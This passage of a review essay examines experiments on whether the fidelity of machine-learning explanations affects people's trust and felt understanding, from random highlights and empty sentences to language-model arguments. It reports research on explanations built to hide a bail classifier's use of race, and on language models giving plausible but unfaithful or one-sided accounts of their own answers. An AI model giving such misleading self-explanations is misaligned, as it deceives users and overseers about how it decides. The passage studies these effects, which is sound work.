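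This account is plausible, but it can fit almost any result. Papenmeier argues that even faithful highlights can violate expectations, because a classifier learns from statistical patterns rather than causes. One can then say that faithful highlights disappointed people if they score lower than no highlights, and that they didn't if the scores are the same. Testing the account requires a separate measure of how surprised people were, which the questionnaire didn't include.

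### A test with job applicants

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, included such a measure. They asked 218 people in an online study to judge how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from 0% to 100%, supposedly from an algorithm. For three applicants the score was accurate, meaning it matched the judgment of six graduate students in a pilot study. For the other three it was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too, so participants could have noticed a problem by comparing them with the CV.

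After each applicant, participants rated how far they agreed that the algorithm had returned a value they expected. Hunsicker and colleagues reversed this rating to measure expectation violation from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.74 for accurate scores and 3.36 for inaccurate ones. People also trusted the algorithm more when its scores were accurate, by 0.44 points, but accuracy had almost no remaining effect on trust after controlling for expectation violation. This is consistent with mistakes reducing trust by violating people's expectations, and it supports the part of Papenmeier's account that concerns accuracy.

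The support is limited because participants answered the questions about expectation and trust on the same page, so someone who disagreed with a score might have marked down both without one causing the other. While writing the paper, Hunsicker and colleagues also shifted their focus to expectation violation from perceived competence, which they had originally registered as the link between accuracy and trust.

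The part of the account about explanations was less well supported. Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that the bar charts would strengthen expectation violations when the scores were wrong, because people could compare the bars with the CV, but the charts had no such effect. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores in their own judgments than people who didn't.

This doesn't refute the idea that random highlights disappoint people. The study had no random explanations, and the bars always agreed with the score beside them. The question was also about whether people had expected the *value*, so someone who expected the score but found the bars bizarre would have reported no violated expectation. A proper test would use random explanations and measure whether people had expected the explanation itself.

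The bar charts also raised subjective understanding, from an average of 2.58 without them to 3.04 with them on a five-point scale. Papenmeier's faithful highlights did not. One possible reason is that readers can usually guess why a filter called a tweet offensive, but would struggle to guess why a decent CV got a suitability score of 20%. The bars also showed the direction and size of each feature's effect, while the highlights only marked words. And Hunsicker and colleagues asked people whether they understood how the algorithm works, which is hard to tell from the output alone.

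The job scores also didn't come from a real algorithm. The researchers set the scores and drew the bars to match, so the bars could be consistent with a score but could not be faithful to a process that produced it. The gain in subjective understanding shows that people can feel better informed by this kind of explanation, but it doesn't show whether a faithful explanation would have increased that feeling more than an unfaithful one.

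Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues returned to the relationship between user trust, accuracy and explanations in a longer journal article, *It's Complicated* (2022). Hunsicker and colleagues cite it, among other studies, to support the point that people's trust in a system and their willingness to follow it don't always go together. There was some sign of this in the 2019 experiment, where people who saw the 97% filter without highlights reported the most trust but rarely followed it when it was wrong. These findings concern trust, so they don't show whether random highlights lower perceived understanding for filters other than the 76% one.

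## Do other experiments that varied fidelity agree?

Most of the other experiments agree with Papenmeier's result for the 76% filter. People tend to feel they understand a program somewhat better when they get a better explanation, but the differences are often small enough to be due to chance. Several experiments that researchers cite on this question measured only trust or how accurate people thought the program was. The researchers also made explanations worse in different ways, some much easier for users to notice than others.

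### Deeper trees for a wine classifier

Zhang and colleagues varied fidelity by changing the depth of a surrogate tree. Their program sorted wines into two regions using seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity, and 57 psychology students tried to do the same. One group had no tree, and the other three had a tree one, two or three questions deep, which stayed on screen while they worked. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without, and the groups with trees then classified another 60 without the tree.

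Students given deeper trees rated their understanding higher (F(2,41) = 12.2, p < 0.001). F is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, and would be around 1 if depth made no difference. Their accuracy, however, was about the same at all three depths, and much higher than that of students without a tree. Students took roughly three times as long to decide with the deepest tree as with the shallowest.

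Zhang and colleagues attribute the equal accuracy to a ceiling effect, meaning that people already scored so high that a better explanation could help little. They think students cared more about being right than being quick, so a more complicated tree slowed them down but didn't make them less accurate. They add that many tasks in a large explainable AI research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA were also too easy for explanations to improve performance.

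Another possibility is that the three trees were about equally faithful. Students with a tree on the screen can follow its branches, so their accuracy mostly reflects how often the tree agrees with the program. Zhang and colleagues don't report that rate for each tree. If the shallowest tree agreed on 95% of wines and the deepest on 99%, a student who followed them perfectly would get only two or three more wines right out of 60 with the deepest tree.

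In that case, fidelity would be an unlikely reason for the difference in ratings. Depth also changes how complicated a tree is. A deeper tree can include more of the wine's measurements, and people may feel better informed by it even if it is no more faithful. The understanding score included a rating of how detailed the tree was. To separate fidelity from complexity, researchers could pad the one-question tree with questions whose answers never change the label, until it looks as thorough as the deepest tree. This would leave its fidelity unchanged.

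The experiment also leaves open whether people feel they understand the program better with a tree than without one. Zhang and colleagues asked the group without a tree how well they understood the program, but reported only how much that group trusted it. Students trusted the program less with either of the two shallower trees than with no tree, so a very simple explanation may make a program seem worse.

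### Highlights that miss the target

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the look of the explanation the same and changed only where it pointed. The researchers showed 200 people a series of curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers made each curve from random ups and downs, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily pick out the added one by eye.

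Shading on the curve showed people where to look, but not whether there was a peak or a valley there. The shading was in the right place for one group. For the other three, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right region. Each person made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Shading in the right region | Correct predictions (guessing gets 50%) | Described the right pattern |
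|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With 70% or 55% of the shading in the right region, most people seem to have been guessing. Nobody in those groups got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 11 percentage points, and it was about 13 in both groups. The 85% group scored 6.6 points lower than the 100% group, but the confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so it's unclear whether 85% was worse.

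Perceived understanding fell less steeply. In the group with fully correct shading, 59% of people agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Combining the last two groups gives a drop of about 20 points, with an approximate confidence interval from 3 to 37. Fidelity probably affected how well people felt they understood the AI, but more than a third of those with badly placed shading still said they understood it.

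People in this experiment couldn't tell from the shading that it was in the wrong place. But they could notice that they kept getting answers wrong during the 20 predictions with feedback, which may be why fewer of them felt they understood. Despite the feedback, when the shading was even partly misplaced, people who rated their understanding higher were hardly any better at predicting the AI than people who rated it lower.

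The percentages in this experiment measure how much of the shading was in the right region, so they can't be compared with percentages for label agreement, such as the roughly 75% for Papenmeier's random highlights. Baer and colleagues also had no group without shading, so they couldn't test whether badly placed shading is worse than none.

Several earlier experiments compared real explanation methods with different fidelity scores. In a 2022 experiment, Colin and colleagues gave people saliency maps and asked them to predict a classifier's labels for new images. They found no clear link between a method's fidelity score and how well people predicted, and on some sets of images people did worse with the more faithful methods. But saliency maps from different methods also differ in appearance and complexity, the same problem as with the wine trees.

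### Reasons with nothing in them

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the copying machine experiment to software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan a diet for their mother, using a mock-up of a phone app that recommended meals. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was about a recommendation.

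Other researchers usually cite this experiment for its finding that empty explanations drew about as much trust as real ones. But Eiband and colleagues also asked people whether they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results. Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed, compared with 8 of the 10 who saw empty explanations and 6 of the 10 who saw real ones. Four of those six agreed strongly, so the average rating, calculated from the published answers, was slightly higher for real explanations:

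| Explanations | Average rating of having understood (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Empty | 3.8 |
| Real | 4.0 |

Having some explanation seems to have made a difference, even in this small sample. The comparison between empty and real explanations is much less certain. The difference was 0.2 points, with an approximate confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so real explanations could have been almost a full point better.

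Papenmeier's random highlights, by contrast, lowered perceived understanding compared with no highlights. One reason may be that the app's empty sentences weren't false. An app that works out a diet does need someone's weight, so nothing in the explanation would seem wrong to a user. Random highlights seem to mark "off" and "my" as the words that made a tweet offensive, which most readers would find strange.

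In a larger experiment with empty explanations, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people judged at what age imaginary Americans should start to claim their state pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone did ten practice cases and saw the best age after each. One group of 63 got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", and the rest got a useful one, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

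People who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 years after none. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were useful or empty. Shymanski and colleagues also asked people whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases, made the cases easier and given them insight for later cases. Empty explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on these questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09) but was too large for the researchers to conclude that the two kinds were equivalent.

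This experiment is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because the program was a pension calculator and the test measured whether people had learned to choose a good age. The questions about the explanations also covered more than understanding. Still, the experiment shows that people can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one, even when they learn less from it.

Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, not just with no explanation, but few have done so. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an experiment with 128 people, added explanations written by a language model to diagrams of the kind used in explainable AI. It reports that this raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43). Because no group read empty text, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the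 explanations.

### Odd highlights and false charts

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested highlights that looked obviously wrong. They showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest. Some students saw no explanation, some saw red boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, and others saw boxes around patches of fur or background trees.

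The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new pictures correctly. This resembles forward simulation, but Nourani and colleagues used the answers to measure how accurate people thought the classifier was. Students who had seen the odd boxes expected more mistakes than the other two groups, although the classifier had been equally accurate for all three. Sensible boxes gave no advantage over no explanation, which fits Papenmeier's finding that faithful highlights did no better than none.

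In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, odd boxes lowered people's estimates at both levels of accuracy, with no sign that the effect differed between them. In Papenmeier's experiment, by contrast, random highlights clearly lowered perceived understanding for only one of the three filters. But Nourani and colleagues had only ten students per group, so they could easily have missed such a difference.

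Their experiment didn't really test fidelity, because there was no classifier for the boxes to describe accurately or inaccurately. Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that a real classifier might rely on a patch of grass. They also didn't ask students how well they understood the classifier. The closest question was how well the boxes explained each answer, and students rated the odd boxes much lower.

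Wang, Zhou and colleagues set out to vary fidelity in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. At the University of Technology Sydney, they built a program that predicted school students' grades from ten facts, such as absences and study time. They produced explanations with LIME and SHAP, then edited them by hand so that some matched the true importance of each feature and others departed far from it. Thirty people predicted grades for new students with each kind of explanation and with none.

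Wang and colleagues found that reported trust didn't differ significantly between people who saw faithful explanations, unfaithful explanations or none. They also measured what they call behaviour-based trust, the share of people's decisions that were appropriate. Faithful and unfaithful explanations both raised this share compared with no explanation, and the researchers found no difference between the two.

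The share of appropriate decisions measures something closer to actual understanding than to trust. There are two reasons to doubt the apparent result that false explanations helped people as much as true ones. People were supposed to use the true importance of the features as well as the explanations, so they may have been able to make appropriate decisions despite a false explanation. Each person also did only two tasks with each kind of explanation from each method, which makes the scores very coarse.

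The "faithful" explanations may not have been very faithful either. Wang and colleagues judged faithfulness by how important each feature was to the program overall. But LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions, and a feature that matters little overall can decide one student's grade. Editing an explanation to match the overall ranking could therefore have made it less accurate for that student.

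The same people also saw explanations that differed in robustness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They made more appropriate decisions with the more robust explanations but didn't report trusting them more, so the questionnaire and the measure of behaviour led to different conclusions.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether users could see that an explanation was bad, whether they could judge the program's output for themselves, and what the researchers measured.

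| Experiment | Worse explanation | Looked wrong? | Could users judge the output? | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Random words | Often | Yes | Trust, perceived understanding |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shallower tree | No, but looked simple | Only with feedback | Perceived understanding, accuracy, trust |
| Baer and colleagues | Misplaced shading | No | Only with feedback | Actual and perceived understanding |
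| Eiband and colleagues | Empty sentences | No | Partly | Trust, perceived understanding |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Empty sentences | No | Only after seeing the answer | Test performance, satisfaction |
| Nourani and colleagues | Boxes in odd places | Yes | Yes | Perceived accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | False feature importance | Probably not | Partly | Trust, appropriate decisions |

People reacted most clearly against explanations that looked wrong. They thought less of the program when it gave random words or boxes around background trees than when it gave no explanation. Their opinion didn't drop in this way with empty sentences, or with false feature importance in the Sydney experiment. A chart that wrongly shows travel time mattering more than absences still looks reasonable, because either could affect a student's grades.

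Experiments disagree about how random highlights affect trust. Papenmeier and colleagues found that they reduced trust in their 76%-accurate filter for offensive tweets. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that randomly highlighted words made people trust a deception classifier's predictions more, though real highlights increased trust further. People who can judge the output themselves usually also know what a good reason for it would be, which may explain the difference. Readers of the offensive tweets could probably see that the wrong words were highlighted. It is much harder to tell from a text whether its writer is lying, so people looking for lies had little idea which words should be highlighted.

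Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, found more direct evidence that knowing the subject affects how people respond to fidelity. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers, such as one that told two lung conditions apart on X-rays. Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and came with a made-up fidelity score that was very high or very low. People who didn't know the subject tended to go by the score, while those who did went by whether the highlight matched their knowledge, even when the score indicated that the explanation was false. The experiment measured only trust, and some of the results for non-experts were not statistically significant.

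The choice of outcome also makes the experiments seem to disagree more than they do. Four of them compared better and worse explanations on questions about understanding without making one kind visibly more complicated. The table expresses each difference as a number of standard deviations, so that scales of different lengths are comparable. All the figures except the one for Shymanski and colleagues are calculated from the published results. The figure for Baer and colleagues assumes that people's underlying ratings follow a bell curve.

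| Experiment | Comparison | Advantage of the better explanation | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier | Faithful or random highlights, average of three filters | 0.4 | 101 and 92 |
| Baer and colleagues | Shading 100% correct, or 70% and 55% | 0.5 | 51 and 98 |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Useful or empty sentences | 0.3 | 63 and 63 |
| Eiband and colleagues | Real or empty sentences | 0.3 | 10 and 10 |

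These figures are surprisingly close. An experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Only Papenmeier's experiment had nearly that many, and only with all three filters combined. So even if better explanations always raised ratings by about this much, some of these experiments would probably find no significant difference.

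The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the four experiments used different tasks, different questions and different kinds of bad explanation. Shymanski and colleagues distinguish random and false explanations from empty ones, and suggest testing the different kinds against each other. None of these experiments made that comparison with a single classifier.

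## Can an untrue explanation that looks sensible make people feel they understand?

An untrue explanation that looks sensible can probably make people feel they understand, but few researchers have studied this directly. In the experiments with the most convincing false explanations, researchers asked people whether they trusted a program, but not how well they understood it. In a more recent experiment, people read a language model's arguments for an AI's answers. They said the arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answers about as often when the answers were wrong as when they were right.

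Papenmeier's random highlights can't answer this question, because they often looked wrong. Baer and colleagues' misplaced shading looked normal, but feedback still gave people a sign that something was wrong. A better test needs an untrue explanation that readers find sensible and can't check.

### A list of rules without race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to make law students trust a classifier that the students would reject if they knew how it worked. It was meant to help US judges decide which defendants to release on bail before trial. The researchers had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 facts about each, and labelled defendants "risky" if they fled or committed another crime after release.

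Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of the 37 facts a classifier should use and which it should leave out. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates. It was a list of if-then rules, one of which labelled African American men "risky" if they paid no rent. It correctly classified 83% of the defendants in the test set.

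Next they used a program to make three surrogates, which were also lists of rules. The program searches for a short, readable list that agrees with the classifier as often as possible, using only the classifier's outputs, not its rules. They changed the program so that they could forbid some facts and reward the inclusion of others.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates. They then answered yes or no when asked whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

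| Rules the student saw | Same label as the classifier | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail time and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages imply groups of about ten, since 9.1% is one person in 11. Even so, if students in the top and bottom rows had been equally willing to deploy the classifier, a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 88% would appear only about once in a thousand experiments. The gap between 70% and 88% is one or two people, so it is unclear whether including the approved facts made any difference. Leaving out race and gender clearly made a difference, and the reasons students wrote down support this. Students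 answered this way even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani measured only trust. They didn't ask students how well they understood the classifier or whether they believed that it ignored race. We can't infer the answers from the trust figures either. The students who saw the real rules trusted the classifier least but may well have understood it best.

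### Two meanings of fidelity

A list that leaves out race can imitate a classifier that uses race, because other facts reveal a person's race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two facts, one forbidden and one acceptable, always have the same value. The classifier uses only the forbidden fact and the explanation uses only the acceptable one, so the explanation agrees with the classifier 100% of the time even though it gives the wrong reason for every decision.

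In real data the facts are less closely tied, so they also prove a limit on how much agreement an explanation loses by leaving out the forbidden facts:

disagreement with the classifier ≤ a + 2b + c

Here a is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier, and b is how often the classifier disagrees with the best substitute classifier that doesn't use the forbidden facts. The extra disagreement from explaining the substitute without those facts is c, which should be close to zero because the substitute doesn't use them. The factor of 2 appears because the proof goes from the real classifier to the substitute and back. If a and b are both 1% and c is zero, an explanation that never mentions race can match the classifier on at least 97% of cases. The term b is small when the forbidden facts can be inferred from the remaining ones, as race can be inferred from a zip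 code.

The word "fidelity" can therefore mean two things. Lakkaraju and Bastani use it for agreement on outputs, and all three surrogates have high fidelity in that sense. If it means a truthful account of what drove the decision, the two lists without race have low fidelity. A user can't tell from a reported fidelity of 98% whether an explanation is truthful in this second sense. One way to check is to change a defendant's race and leave everything else the same. The classifier's label would sometimes change, but the label from a list without race never would. Ordinary test cases don't show this difference, because in them race changes together with the facts that reveal it.

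Whether the lists were false also depends on how the students read them. The list that 88% of students accepted was about 98% right as a summary of which defendants get which label, and false only as a list of what the classifier uses. Xuan and colleagues argue that users' reasoning is not solely to blame for such misunderstandings, and that researchers know little about how gaps in an explanation combine with readers' assumptions. The bail experiment probably involved both a gap and an assumption, because the lists left out race and the students seem to have concluded that the classifier didn't use it.

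Six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. Letting users ask for different explanations might help, but six people are too few to show that it does.

### Explanations for labels chosen at random

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested false explanations on 162 people. Participants believed they were labelling data with help from a system called SAL3, whose output they would have found hard to judge. They had to say whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether a water source was safe to drink. Each person judged eight cases from two of these three topics. They gave their own answer, saw SAL3's, and then kept or changed theirs.

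SAL3 picked its labels at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw explanations, which the researchers produced by looking up similar cases in the data. If at least 60% of the similar cases had the label SAL3 had picked, the researchers gave that percentage as the reason. For example, the reason for a "low risk" label might be that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. If the share was lower, the researchers instead listed a few features and claimed that SAL3 would have chosen the other label if those features had had different values.

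People who saw explanations trusted SAL3 more, on a four-point scale (odds ratio 2.68, confidence interval 1.36 to 5.31), and ended up more confident in their answers. When SAL3 disagreed with their first answer, they were also more likely to switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 30% of people without explanations switched, a ratio of 2.18 would mean about 48% of people with explanations did.

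Sadeghi and colleagues did not measure perceived understanding, and confidence in an answer is no substitute for it.

The "misleading" explanations also contained useful information. They were false as accounts of SAL3, which had no reasons for its decisions, but their percentages came from real data. If 86% of similar people have a low risk of stroke, that is a fair reason to expect the same of this person. The presence of a percentage also hinted at whether SAL3 was right, since it was right in four of the six cases with a percentage and two of the six without. Some of the people who switched may have been using the data sensibly.

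The experiment compared false explanations with no explanation, not with true ones. The only true explanation of a SAL3 label is that the program picked it at random, and few people would have trusted the system after reading that. So the experiment shows that false explanations can raise trust, but not whether they raise it as much as true explanations of a working classifier would. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations have more influence when people can't judge the output for themselves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they used only hard tasks.

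### What people believe after a false explanation

Other experiments with deliberately wrong explanations measured how well people did a task. In one by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. Baer and colleagues point out that these experiments measure the combined performance of the person and the AI, so a wrong explanation could lower the score regardless of what people believe about how the AI works.

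Some evidence suggests that false beliefs last. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites research in which people got correct advice with wrong explanations. They picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. Their beliefs changed, but we can't tell from this whether they felt they understood the AI.

### Text that explains a diagram

Language models can write a fluent explanation of almost any output, whether or not the explanation is true. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a language model's explanations of diagrams raised perceived understanding. The diagrams included a LIME chart for heart attack risk and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given each diagram and wrote a short text about what the AI was for, how to read the diagram and what it showed in this case.

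All 128 participants saw seven diagrams twice, once with the texts and once without. Each time, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rating was 3.61 without the texts and 3.96 with them. Ratings rose for all seven diagrams, by 0.19 to 0.53 points. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model produced a similar increase of 0.43. Trust in the prediction, measured separately, rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

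The sample was unusual in that most participants had a university degree and 59% said they used explainable AI tools at least once a week, which few members of the public do. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the increase was about the same among those 75.

The study did not test actual understanding. The researchers accept that the texts may have helped people understand, or may only have created an "illusion" of understanding by sounding logical. They also point out that the diagram may misrepresent the AI and the text may misdescribe the diagram. But they did not compare true texts with false ones, so a false text might have been just as good at making people feel they understood.

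It is also unclear what the ratings refer to. Someone who has just learned that yellow marks the suspicious part of a circuit board understands the diagram better, and may report this as understanding the model. Readers of the circuit board text were also told that such heatmaps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a good reason to think well of the system but doesn't explain how it works.

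### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to comparing true and false texts. They showed people eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right.

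The study had five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the working the model writes out before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the other two groups, a different language model wrote an explanation after R1 had answered. The explanation gave reasons for the answer in one group, and reasons both for and against it in the other.

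After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. This is close to a rating of perceived understanding, although it asks about the explanation's help and not about how much the person understands in the end. The percentages for right and wrong answers in the two "helped" columns are calculated from the published totals:

| Explanation | "Helped" when answer was right | "Helped" when answer was wrong | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
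|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 54% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% | 66% | 51% |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 84% | 82% | 74% | 58% |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 76% | 69% | 68% | 47% |

When the other model argued only for the answer, people said the explanation helped them understand in 84% of cases where the answer was right and 82% where it was wrong. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, but this hardly affected how often people said it helped them.

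They also found these arguments helpful more often than R1's own reasoning trace, 83% of the time versus 56.5% across right and wrong answers. This difference is probably real, because it would be about twice its standard error even if each person had given the same response to all eight problems, leaving effectively 25 responses per group.

But R1's trace may not be a true account of how R1 reached its answer, and Palod and colleagues cite evidence that such traces often aren't. A trace can also be long and untidy, while the other model wrote its argument to be read. And an outside model may happen to describe R1's method correctly, since many physics problems have only one obvious solution. The experiment shows that people can feel helped by an account from a model that took no part in producing the answer, but not that they prefer false accounts to true ones.

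Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. People shown one-sided arguments accepted 14 percentage points more of the right answers than people shown no explanation, and 4 points more of the wrong ones. Their error-finding score was 16 points, compared with 6 for the group without an explanation. With only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments informed people.

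When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they were more likely to accept the answer (87% of the time, versus 36% when they didn't) but less likely to judge it correctly (56% versus 67%).

### How true are models' explanations of themselves?

A language model can also act as the classifier and explain its own label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that these self-explanations are nearly always true, which makes it matter more that people find them convincing. Asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. The model may also give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to agree with the user.

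Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much self-explanations reveal. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no classifications such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave a label and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its label for a similar case, which differed in at most two features, both with the explanation and without it. The researchers calculated

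gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 33%, because the explanations removed a third of the errors. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Self-explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides, but most of the errors remain.

Some errors are unavoidable because a language model may give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that this makes the usual tests of fidelity unsuitable for self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this inconsistency for two of the models. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91%. The actual gain was 35%, so inconsistent answers account for only a small part of the shortfall.

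Some explanations were badly misleading. For about 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, and a reader who saw only the first case would have no reason to doubt it.

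The income data showed little sign that models were hiding the use of race or sex, as the surrogates did in the bail experiment. Explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in race, sex or age, but they were more likely to do so when the cases differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues think this is mainly because the reasoning is hard to put into words.

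They also replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same label. These other models had no access to the first model's workings, but their explanations produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues take the small but consistent advantage as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Still, another model's plausible guess provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible explanation can therefore be useful even if it comes from a model that didn't make the decision, provided that the two models tend to decide in similar ways.

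The predictors in that study were all language models, so it measured neither perceived nor actual understanding in people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people, who read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They predicted better when they could also read GPT-4's explanation, so self-explanations can improve actual understanding. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction, but not how well they understood the model overall.

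Training can make models' explanations of their own decisions more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on one-word explanations, which they chose using a method that ranks words by importance. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks they tried, and there were signs of improvement on longer explanations and new tasks. However, the training explanations were accurate only to the extent that the method ranked the words correctly.

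## When the explanation is faithful, do people understand as much as they think?

Doi and colleagues made explanations more faithful, but people can still misjudge how well they understand a faithful explanation. In the main experiment on this question, people studied faithful explanations of a loan classifier and rated their understanding above the middle of the scale. They then got about a third of the test questions right, and most had lowered their ratings by the time they had seen their scores. Other experiments suggest that this happens partly because people draw conclusions that a true explanation doesn't support, and partly because many hardly look at it. Researchers have found more ways to lower people's confidence than to raise their understanding.

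### Rating, testing and rating again

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to SHAP explanations. Participants played a private lender on a crowdlending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's predicted risk of default. Red shading marked details that raised a request's risk above the 32% average, and blue shading marked details that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed the size of the effect. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load 16 different requests, or invent a request and see its predicted risk.

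The researchers supervised 40 people from a university mailing list by video call, and another 107 people, all with degrees, took part online by themselves. The online group first spent about five minutes with the predictions alone. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the program made its predictions, and answered eight test questions. Finally, they saw how many answers they had got right, along with the correct answers and SHAP explanations for them. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step:

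| Step just completed | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings of their understanding by at least one point. Participants had learned something about which loans were risky, but seldom enough to pick the right risk range. Supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and online participants 2.66, compared with about 1.87 expected from guessing. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the groups scored 0.16 and 0.13. They did better at getting close to the right range, with predictions off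 by an average of 1.07 and 1.22 ranges, compared with 1.5 for someone who always chose the middle range.

### How much of the drop was overconfidence?

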